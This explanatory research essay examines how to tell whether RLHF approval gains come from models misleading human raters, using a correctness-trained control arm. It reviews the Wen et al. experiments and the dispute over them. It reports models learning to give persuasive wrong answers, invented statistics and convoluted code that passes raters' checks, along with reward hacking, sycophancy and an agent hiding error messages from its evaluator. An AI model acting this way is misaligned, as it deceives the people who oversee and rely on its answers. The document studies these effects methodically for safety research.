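# Using a correctness-trained control arm to tell whether a model's approval gains come from exploiting human raters

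## The question the control arm is meant to answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation, and it did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. But people sometimes approve wrong answers, so training that rewards approval will also reward some wrong answers.

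When raters approve more of a model's answers after training, the model may have become better at the task or better at getting raters to approve wrong answers. One way to find out which is to train a second copy of the same model on correctness instead of approval, keep everything else the same, and compare how often raters approve each copy's wrong answers. The two copies are the approval arm and the correctness arm, as in a clinical trial.

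### How training on approval works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a model on examples of questions and good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy is the model being trained, which turns prompts into answers, and the starting model is the policy before the last step.

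Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices, with no separate measure of whether the answers are true. The reward model gives each answer a score, and developers often fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the scores that best match their choices will rank the wrong answer higher.

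Some tasks have too few human judgements to train a reward model, so developers write a rule to replace it. For example, raters who have a few minutes to check a computer program tend to run a couple of simple tests, so a developer can imitate them by rewarding any program that passes the two simplest tests available.

The last step also needs a brake, since a policy can drift a long way in pursuit of a high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the KL distance, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution for an ideal case, in which training strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty. For each prompt, the trained policy then gives an answer the probability

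new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

where β sets how hard training pushes against the penalty, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this picture invents no new answers. It takes those the starting model could already give and moves weight towards the ones with a high reward.

### Three rewards and two rates

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in RLHF. The first is correctness, which is what the developer wants. An answer earns 1 if it agrees with the ground truth, such as an answer key or a full set of software tests, and 0 otherwise. The second is human approval, which the developer can find out by asking raters. An answer earns 1 if a rater, usually short of time, calls it correct. The third is the proxy reward, an automatic stand-in for approval that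 comes from a reward model or a rule. Training uses the proxy because people cannot rate every training output.

Raters take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and a proxy that imitates them picks up the same weaknesses and adds some of its own. If a policy learns to write gibberish that scores well on a reward model, people will reject the gibberish and approval will fall. Weaknesses that the proxy and raters share are more troublesome, because wrong answers that exploit them get past both. Choosing a proxy carefully narrows the gap between it and the true reward but doesn't close it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all possible policies, no imperfect proxy is unhackable unless one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training.

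To see how approval and correctness come apart, suppose that raters check 100 answers from a policy that gets half of them right. (The numbers here and below are invented for illustration.)

| | Raters call it correct | Raters call it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The rater true positive rate is the share of correct answers that raters call correct, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The rater false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters call correct, here 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Overall approval follows from these two rates and the policy's accuracy:

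approval = share correct × true positive rate + share wrong × false positive rate

which gives 60 per cent. Now suppose that after training raters approve 70 answers in 100. The policy has an approval gain of ten points, and it could have come by it in very different ways. If the two rates have stayed where they were, the policy must now get 75 answers right, of which raters approve 60, together with 10 of the 25 wrong ones. But a policy that still gets only 50 right will also reach 70 if raters now approve 30 of its 50 wrong answers instead of 20. The rater false positive rate has then gone from 40 to 60 per cent, and the policy is no better at the task than before.

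### Four explanations of an approval gain

Approval can rise because the policy has really improved. It gets more answers right, and raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones. Anyone with the ground truth can check this by counting correct answers. But if the rater false positive rate has also risen, the count isn't enough to tell whether the model is exploiting raters, because that rate can rise for several reasons, some of which don't involve exploitation.

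Raters can approve a larger share of a model's wrong answers because the model has become more able, which makes its remaining errors harder to spot. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that the people who rate ChatGPT's answers already face this difficulty, because as the model grows more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle". The share can also rise when the remaining errors haven't changed at all. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers, half on easy questions and half on hard ones, and raters miss 20 per cent of the errors on easy questions and 60 per cent on hard ones. They approve 5 of the easy group and 15 of the hard group, or 40 per cent overall. If the model then learns to solve all the easy questions, only the 25 wrong answers to hard questions are left, and raters still approve 15 of those, which is 60 per cent.

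Approval may also rise because the model's writing style has changed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluate model output rely heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations, which can mask factual errors. Almost any further training changes how a model writes. Its answers may grow longer or tidier because the training tasks call for a certain format, and raters may then approve more of both its right and wrong answers. A change in style can also affect legibility, which is how easily a person can tell from an answer whether it is right.

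The remaining explanation, and the one that worries people, is that the training rewarded whatever gets wrong answers approved. Some of the wrong answers the starting model might give to a prompt would fool a rater. If the proxy scores these higher than the other wrong answers, the formula above moves weight towards them. Suppose 40 per cent of the wrong answers to a prompt would fool a rater, and the factor e^(β × reward) is on average 2.25 times as large for these as for the others. After training, 60 per cent of the wrong answers to that prompt would fool a rater. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the same kind of condition for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, which grows when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

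Separating a change of manner from this last explanation takes some care. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and length bias as a familiar side effect. If a policy became long-winded because the proxy rewarded length, and length hides errors from raters, then the reward did cause the rise in approved errors. A change of manner is a rival explanation only to the extent that it would also have happened under some other reward.

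### Why before and after is not enough

If raters judged only the starting model and the approval arm, a rise in their false positive rate, say from 40 to 60 per cent, would not distinguish between the last three explanations, because all three predict it.

Other fields call this the one-group pretest–posttest design. *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education* includes a classroom exercise in which participants look for threats to the validity of such a study. The exercise teaches that the design cannot establish a cause while other explanations of the change remain. Research on language models has the same limitation. Shapira and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on whether RLHF increases sycophancy, describe the evidence as mostly observational and note that it often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction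 is responsible.

Closer inspection of the approval arm's wrong answers gives limited help in telling whether the model is exploiting raters. The answers may be fluent, well organised and hard to fault, but they would look that way whether the model had become more able or training had selected them for their effect on raters.

### What the correctness arm adds

The correctness arm starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, algorithm and number of training steps. Only the reward differs. A verifier, the program or model that checks an answer against the ground truth, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however persuasive. This is an ordinary way to train a model. Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest of the main methods developers apply after a model's initial training, and it raises performance in fields such as mathematics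 and programming where a machine can check the result. Wen and colleagues ran such an arm in their own study, whose findings are in dispute.

The formula for the ideal case shows why correctness is a good reward for a control. Every wrong answer to a prompt earns 0, so e^(β × reward) equals 1 for all of them, and training divides the probability of each by the same Z. Convincing and clumsy wrong answers therefore become rarer by the same factor, and the share of wrong answers to that prompt that would fool a rater doesn't change. Across a set of prompts, the rater false positive rate can still rise, because errors disappear from the questions the policy learns to solve and persist on the hard ones, as in the example of the 25 hard questions. Correctness training thus preserves this side effect of ability without rewarding persuasion.

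In actual training, a neural network answers all prompts with the same parameters, so what it learns on some prompts changes its answers to others, including how it words its mistakes. It may also make new mistakes that are subtler than any the starting model was likely to make. The formula does not give the size of these effects in a particular model, so measuring them requires training the correctness arm and showing its wrong answers to raters.

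Suppose the rater false positive rate is 40 per cent for the starting model and 60 per cent for the approval arm. If it is 58 per cent for the correctness arm, almost all of the rise also happens without any reward for approval, so ability or the general effects of training are the more likely cause. If it is 42 per cent, nearly all of the rise depends on which reward the policy received.

That second result supports a causal claim, because the experimenter varied only the reward. But the claim covers every effect of the reward. A correctness reward will often produce the more accurate policy, and it does nothing to encourage readable explanations. Part of the gap between the two arms may therefore come from differences in ability and style rather than from weaknesses that the proxy shares with the raters.

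### Exploitation as a matter of cause

Exploitation here means only a rise in approval of wrong answers caused by training on a reward that shares the raters' weaknesses. An honest error is a wrong answer that fools raters for reasons other than a reward for fooling them. The two can't be told apart by looking at a wrong answer alone. Comparing the arms can estimate how many approved errors per hundred were added by training on approval, but it can't identify which ones.

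Exploitation in this sense is related to reward hacking, but it does not require performance to suffer. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes judging that performance against a base policy. A policy may have both improved and exploited its raters if, in the same training run, its correct answers rise from 50 to 55 in 100 and the rater false positive rate on its errors rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

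The definition also does not require intent, so it falls short of a charge of deception. The reweighting in the formula would favour convincing errors even if the policy had no representation of a rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats misleading behaviour similarly. It measures how far an evaluator who sees only part of what happened overestimates a policy's performance, and compares that with the overestimate for a reference policy, loosely described as the policy that would have resulted without some intervention. In the paper's main example, the evaluator reads only a log, and an assistant installing software can redirect error messages so that they never reach it. If the evaluator is too trusting of a log without errors, training on the evaluator's feedback makes hiding the messages the best policy. This result depends on what the evaluator sees,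 what the evaluator believes on seeing it and what the training rewards, and requires no assumption about what the assistant is trying to do.

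## The published test and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran this comparison with human raters. They trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval and found that people then approved many more of the models' wrong answers. A correctness-trained control arm, described in an appendix, produced a much smaller rise. Another group has since rerun part of the experiment, found faults in the training set-up, and questioned how much the result has to do with ordinary RLHF.

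### Two tasks and three proxies

In both tasks, a computer can check answers against a ground truth. For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories and articles. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 English words. From each question's original four options, the experimenters kept the correct one, which three to five people had settled on without a time limit, and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes. The policy picks an option and writes an argument for it, but only the option determines whether its answer counts as correct.

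The programming experiment used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. The policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The starting models, LLaMA-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, are small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each. Before reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 531 examples of answers with arguments and Deepseek-Coder on 2,148 reference programs so that each could attempt its task.

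They then built three proxy rewards, two for reading and one for programming. The task-specific reading proxy is a reward model that imitates people's verdicts on answers and arguments to questions like these. The general reading proxy is a reward model they trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The programming proxy is the rule from the previous section, which rewards any program that passes the two simplest tests. A test counts as simple if many of the starting model's programs pass it.

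The rule came from a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater and another. The full set of tests, which defines correctness, had a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts. The rule therefore predicted approval better than correctness did, so a policy trained on it is rewarded for passing the kinds of checks people run as well as for solving the problem.

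Training against each proxy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) gave three approval arms.

### How people rated the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork for the reading task, and 20 students, mostly of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. Each rater practised on ten items. The experimenters then dropped those who did badly, including some who always accepted the model's argument and some who appeared to have copied their judgments from ChatGPT, and kept 35 readers and 10 programmers.

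Raters who judged answers about a passage had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. Programmers who judged code had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. Raters didn't know which model had produced an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice. They gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Only 75 or 100 counted as approval, so an "unsure" vote counted against the answer. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones.

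The experimenters drew 250 questions for each dataset. On 200 of them, the starting model and the approval arm were both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one of the models was right. The experimenters reweighted the verdicts so that overall approval reflected the full mix of questions. But they calculated the rater false positive rate only on questions that both models had answered wrongly, which leaves about 100 questions per comparison.

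This restriction rules out one rival explanation without a control arm. Both models' errors come from the same questions, so the rate can't rise merely because the easy questions have dropped out. But a more able or more fluent model could still make subtler mistakes on the same question.

### Where the extra approval came from

| | Reading, task-specific proxy | Reading, general proxy | Programming, two-test rule |
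|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gain (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rater false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness changed little in any setting. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can produce large changes in a policy, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general proxy. The two reading columns start from different false positive rates, even though the starting model is the same, because each column covers only the questions that both the starting model and that column's approval arm got wrong.

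The first two rows allow a further calculation. Approval counts correct answers that raters approved and wrong answers that raters approved. The raters' error rate counts correct answers that they rejected and, again, wrong answers that they approved. Adding the two rates therefore gives the share of correct answers plus twice the share of answers that were both wrong and approved, so that

wrong and approved = (approval + rater error rate − share correct) ÷ 2

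In the invented table of 100 answers above, approval is 60, the raters' error rate is 30 and the share correct is 50. The formula correctly gives 20.

For the approval arm on the general proxy, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2, or 9.3 points, while total approval rose by 9.4 points. In the programming task, both figures are about 14.3 points if correctness stayed level. Nearly all of the extra approval in these two settings therefore went to wrong answers. The result was worse on the task-specific proxy, where the share of wrong but approved answers rose by nearly 11 points and approval rose by only 6, because the share of correct and approved answers fell by about 5 points. A small rise in correctness would change these figures by half as much.

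Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters or a lack of effort could explain the result. Depending on the setting, 71 to 90 per cent of raters made more errors judging the approval arm's outputs than the starting model's. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten participants. Readers used their full three minutes on both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the approval arm's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, but still made more mistakes.

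### How the wrong answers got past the raters

Raters' comments gave some idea of what had changed. On the reading task both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while raters found the approval arm's persuasive. On a question about how open-access publishing affects publishers' funds, the approval arm chose the wrong option and backed it with figures for how much open access would save the British and American economies. A rater approved the answer because of those figures. The starting model also contradicted itself more often than the approval arm, for example by defending one option and finishing with the other.

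In programming, wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test that a rater wrote, while those from the approval arm could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one from the approval arm passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the one from the starting model passed 58.3 per cent. Raters recognised that the starting model's program was wrong, and its error was in a clearly separate function. They approved the other program, which was a hard-to-follow set of nested loops. Across the sample, the approval arm's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the lines that raters checked first, such as an index that can run off the end of a list.

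These observations would also fit a model that had simply become more capable. To test this, Wen and colleagues adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used it to detect flawed programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. The probe scored 99.3 per cent on that model, where 50 is chance, but did little better than chance on the approval arm. Without a reliable detector for individual answers, the argument that the reward was responsible depends on the correctness arm.

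### The correctness arm

To find out what a perfect reward would do, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the models on correctness. The policy earned a reward if and only if it chose the right option, for reading questions, or wrote a program that passed all the unit tests in APPS, for programming problems. Human raters then judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions.

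Correctness rose on both tasks in the control arm. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rater false positive rate rose much less than in the approval arms. Wen and colleagues concluded that the flaws in the proxy rewards had caused the models to exploit human weaknesses. They also took the rise in correctness as a sign that their reinforcement learning code worked, since a broken training loop could otherwise explain why an approval arm didn't improve at the task.

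The programming task supports the conclusion better than the reading task does. On reading questions, the correctness arm's reward depended only on the option chosen and did nothing to improve its arguments, so these were generally unconvincing. Many raters voted "unsure", which counts as a rejection, so the false positive rate can stay low even when raters don't catch the errors. On programming, raters became more confident about the correctness arm's programs and also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A program has no separate argument that training can leave unimproved, so a low false positive rate on programs is harder to attribute to poor explanations.

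The sample is also small for measuring the false positive rate, which depends only on wrong answers. Even if half of the 160 answers were wrong, the rate would be based on only 80 verdicts. At a rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. That is small enough to distinguish a rise of 24 points from no rise, but too large to estimate precisely how much of the rise also happens under a correctness reward.

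### Stories without their endings

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the test in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR 2026 blog post. They had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They reran the reading task with the general proxy, using the original code, and at first saw the same pattern in training, with the proxy reward rising while correctness fell slightly.

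They then noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter almost every time, answering "A" to about 98 per cent of questions in some runs and "B" in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published also favoured one letter, answering "B" in 88.5 per cent of cases. A policy that always answers "B" will be right about half the time if the correct letters are evenly split, and the approval arms' accuracy was close to 50 per cent.

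Chandna and colleagues traced the behaviour to a setting in the code that cut off each story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because LLaMA-2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but 482 is only about an eighth of that limit. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and cut versions of each story and asked whether the cut version still contained enough to determine the answer beyond doubt. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6 per cent of the training questions and 86.4 per cent of the validation questions. GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story 95 and 92 per cent of the time, so its judgements about sufficiency deserve some but not complete trust.

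The reward models were missing even more information. During reinforcement learning, both received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so neither could check a quotation or an answer against the story. The task-specific one had also been trained on human verdicts without the story in its input. Chandna and colleagues argue that the two faults work together. A policy that cannot find the answer does best to guess, and a reward model that cannot check the guess will reward whichever argument sounds best. On this account, the invented statistics in the open-access example are what one would expect from a policy defending an answer about an article it has mostly not received.

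The published paper contains a hint of this. A training-data table in its appendix lists the policy's input on the reading task as the question and answer options, and the task-specific reward model's input as the question, options, answer and argument. Neither list includes the passage, but a reader could easily take that for shorthand. The main text does not discuss the cutting or say that the reward model works without the passage.

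The faults were milder for programming. The code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs could push a policy towards dense code, which people find hard to read. However, they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

### What the repairs changed

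Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup they had reproduced. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required a newer starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a 128,000-token context window. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it could take into account which quotations matched the story. When they trained the policy against the general proxy under these conditions, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

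Since several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran one more version, which kept the new model and the new instructions but brought back the cut stories and the reward model that wasn't given the story. Accuracy now stayed near chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But correctness no longer fell while the proxy reward rose, even with both faults back in place. They write that the faults were entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original training run. Their last experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because the new model or the new instructions were enough to make the pattern disappear. They didn't separate those two causes, and they acknowledge that either one would show how fragile the original result is.

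Their repaired run covers one of the three settings. They did not retrain with the task-specific proxy, although they expect it to have the same faults. They also did not repair the programming task and retrain on it. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and their academic budget allowed one run at a time.

Chandna and colleagues also had no human raters, so their repaired run provides limited evidence about exploitation. It shows that approval training can improve a policy's accuracy when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. But a policy that gets 72 per cent of questions right may still have learned to make its wrong answers more convincing than the starting model's. They looked for a proxy reward that rises while correctness falls. Exploitation can also happen while correctness rises, and detecting it requires showing the wrong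 answers to people. Their work removes much of the reason to trust the size of the original reading result, but it doesn't measure the corrected figure.

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products that learned from their users' reactions. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same thing happens in standard RLHF, where developers pay annotators to judge answers.

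### The reply from the original team

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. The team describe the study as a "model organism", meaning a model built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. On that view, the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They say that they did not prompt or fine-tune the models to deceive, and that no reward function rewarded deception. They add that training with a reward that a model can game does not count as deliberately eliciting misbehaviour, because much ordinary training would then count too. And because a reward model's flaws differ from those of human raters, they regard the misleading of humans as unintended.

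They defend the realism of their setup by arguing that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories have it. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article. Earlier studies of how weak judges can supervise stronger models also restricted what the judge could read.

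The last point has some merit. At an ordinary reading speed, the human raters could read only about a fifth of an average QuALITY passage in three minutes, but they had the passage and could search it for a quotation or a name. Chandna and colleagues note that the earlier studies gave their judges other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. A reward model with no passage and no such help is a much weaker judge than the raters it stands in for, and may reward arguments that a careful reader with three minutes would reject.

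The point about intention is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with studies that use "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and presented the effect as emerging from standard practice. Designing a flawed reward as part of a model organism is a legitimate way to study a problem, but it gives a different kind of evidence from finding the problem in an ordinary pipeline. In their reply, Wen and colleagues accept that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

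### What the correctness arm could reveal about the faults

Neither side of the exchange uses the correctness arm in its argument, although the arm is directly relevant. If the arms differed only in their reward, the gap between them implies that most of the extra approved errors came from the proxy rewards, whether or not one approves of those rewards. The gap does not show why the proxies were bad. A reward model may favour a confident, well-organised falsehood because it has learned a human weakness for confidence and order, or because it cannot see the story and has nothing else to judge by. Replacing the proxy with a verifier removes both causes, so the correctness arm would give much the same result in either case.

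Wen and colleagues therefore claim more than the comparison supports when they conclude that the proxies led the models to exploit human weaknesses. The human verdicts do show that whatever the proxies rewarded also persuaded people. But a reward model that shares the raters' blind spots would need a different fix from one that cannot read the text, and only the first would tell us much about RLHF in general.

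The correctness arm also serves as a check on the training code, but it could not have caught the missing story in that role either. The verifier for the reading task only compares the chosen letter with the answer key, so correctness can rise even if the reward models for the other arms do not receive the story. The check covers the reinforcement learning algorithm but not the inputs to the reward models, which the correctness arm does not use.

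Shortening the stories given to the policy is a different matter, because the correctness arm also has to answer the questions. Wen and colleagues do not report whether that arm received the same shortened stories as the approval arms, and the re-examination does not address this. If its stories were longer, it differed from the approval arms in information as well as reward, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the reward.

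If the correctness arm had the same shortened stories, the comparison is fair but applies to an unusual situation. When the visible text cannot settle a question, a correctness reward depends on luck, so the policy learns nothing consistent about how to argue. The proxy reward favours the more plausible argument every time. Shortened stories would thus leave the correctness arm with little to learn on most questions, while the approval arm had a steady incentive to become persuasive. The resulting gap is a real effect of the reward, but it is probably wider than it would be if both arms could find the answers.

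The size of the correctness arm's improvement is a rough test of how much of the story it was given. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 13.6 per cent of the validation questions were answerable from the shortened story. A policy that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score about 57 per cent. It could score higher, since a partial story can favour one option without settling the answer, and the wording of the options may give something away. Still, a correctness arm scoring far above 57 per cent on unseen reading questions would be a strong sign that it had received more of the text than the approval arms.

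The correctness arm is more useful for programming, because the suspected fault, the length limit, would affect both arms in the same way. If the limit pushed policies towards dense, unreadable programs, it should have done the same to a correctness arm trained under it, and that arm's wrong programs should have fooled raters about as often. They fooled raters far less often. If the limits were the same, which the paper again does not report, this is evidence against the limit as a sufficient explanation. The limit could still have worsened the problem in combination with the two-test rule, since a short program that handles only simple cases fits within the limit and passes both tests.

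### Later comparisons without human raters

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with human raters of the three-way comparison between a starting model, an approval arm and a correctness arm, either in its original form or with its faults fixed. The closest later work uses a language model instead of human raters.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy was rewarded for the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged each solution eight times. The reward was the average of those judgments. In the correctness arm, an answer checker determined the reward. In another arm, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. They used the answer key for training only in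 the correctness arm, but measured every arm against it.

In the approval arm, the reward from the judge kept rising while its verdicts became less accurate. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. The arm with a critic peaked at 74.7 per cent and kept its gains longer, and the correctness arm reached 77.3 per cent. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the model in the approval arm learned to fool it sooner.

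These results bear on the dispute because the mathematics experiment lacks the faults that Chandna and colleagues found. Each problem contains all the information needed to solve it, the judge received the problem with the full visible solution, and the policy had room to improve and did. Approval and correctness still diverged. The results also suggest some caution about the repaired reading run on QuALITY, which ended while accuracy was high. The approval arm in the mathematics experiment got better before it got worse, and the QuALITY run's 536 training steps may or may not have been enough for a decline to begin.

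However, a language model can have weaknesses that people don't share, so a policy that fools Flash Lite may not fool a human reader. On its own, Flash Lite solved only about two thirds of the problems. Kenton and colleagues also treat the correctness arm's accuracy as an approximate ceiling for the other methods, whereas a control for exploitation would compare how often the judge accepts wrong solutions from each arm. Their main measure of the judge's reliability combines its errors on right and wrong solutions into a single correlation, which can fall even when false positives don't rise.

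They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), with approval, debate and correctness arms and a weaker language model as the judge. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, which handicapped the policy and left it room to improve.

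## Choosing a correctness reward and checking that it is sound

How well a correctness arm works as a control depends on its verifier. The case for using one assumed that every wrong answer earns 0, so that training would not favor a convincing wrong answer over a clumsy one. Real verifiers check something narrower than correctness, such as a letter, a number or a program's output on a few inputs, so they reward some wrong answers. The experimenter has to choose which of these checks to use as the reward, and then find out how often it misjudges an answer.

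### What each reward leaves out

The simplest reward compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. It suits questions with a short answer that people have settled in advance, such as multiple-choice questions and many mathematics problems. It gives no credit for reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on final answers, on 146 competition-style problems. The models got 117 right. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6 per cent of those, and in none of the 13 correct answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

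This affects the control because raters read the reasoning. If a policy reaches right answers by guesswork, careful raters will reject some of them, and the rater true positive rate will fall. A final-answer reward also gives 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so the policy loses nothing by guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training tends to reduce refusals and raise stated confidence, sometimes on wrong answers. On one factual test, DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, and its accuracy on the additional questions it answered was modest. Because raters can mistake a confident wrong guess for a correct answer, the correctness arm may produce more honest errors that fool them than it would if it refused those questions.

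An experimenter who also wants sound reasoning can have the steps checked, usually by a language model. This suits proofs and other tasks where the argument itself is the required output. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to find faults in proofs and using its verdicts to reward the model that writes the proofs. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that scoring the reasoning against a rubric consistently beat rewarding the outcome alone.

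The added judge is a risk for a control arm because good presentation can sway a model as it sways a person. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a policy that was trained against a step-scoring model and lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward once its answers were rephrased. The experimenter can limit this risk by giving a reward of 1 only when the answer matches the key and the judge also passes the reasoning. A wrong answer then gets 0 however well the policy argues for it, and the judge's mistakes affect only which correct answers are rewarded. If the experimenter instead adds the two scores, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets partial credit, so the correctness arm rewards persuasion as the approval arm does.

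Unit tests suit programming because a problem can have too many correct programs to list in an answer key. They do not reward readability or correct behaviour on inputs that the tests omit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that APPS, the collection Wen and colleagues used, has many false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass every test. It also reports that extra tests and filtering cut the estimated false positive rate from 62 to 4 per cent in its own collection, CodeContests.

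Formal proof is the strictest choice. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This suits mathematics that someone has already stated formally, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the proof or whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that the statement was faulty. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can change the problem.

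Formal proof is also awkward for comparing the arms. A rater who can run the kernel will never approve a proof that fails it, so the rater false positive rate would be zero for every policy. The experimenter would instead have to show raters an explanation in ordinary language, which the kernel doesn't check.

### False accepts, false rejects and J

A verifier's false accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Raters make the same two kinds of error, but their error rates have different names here because the study needs both sets.

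Suppose a verifier accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.2. The difference is

J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate

or 0.7 in this case. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training on correctness, samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Only the difference between right and wrong answers drives the learning, so J measures how strong the signal is.

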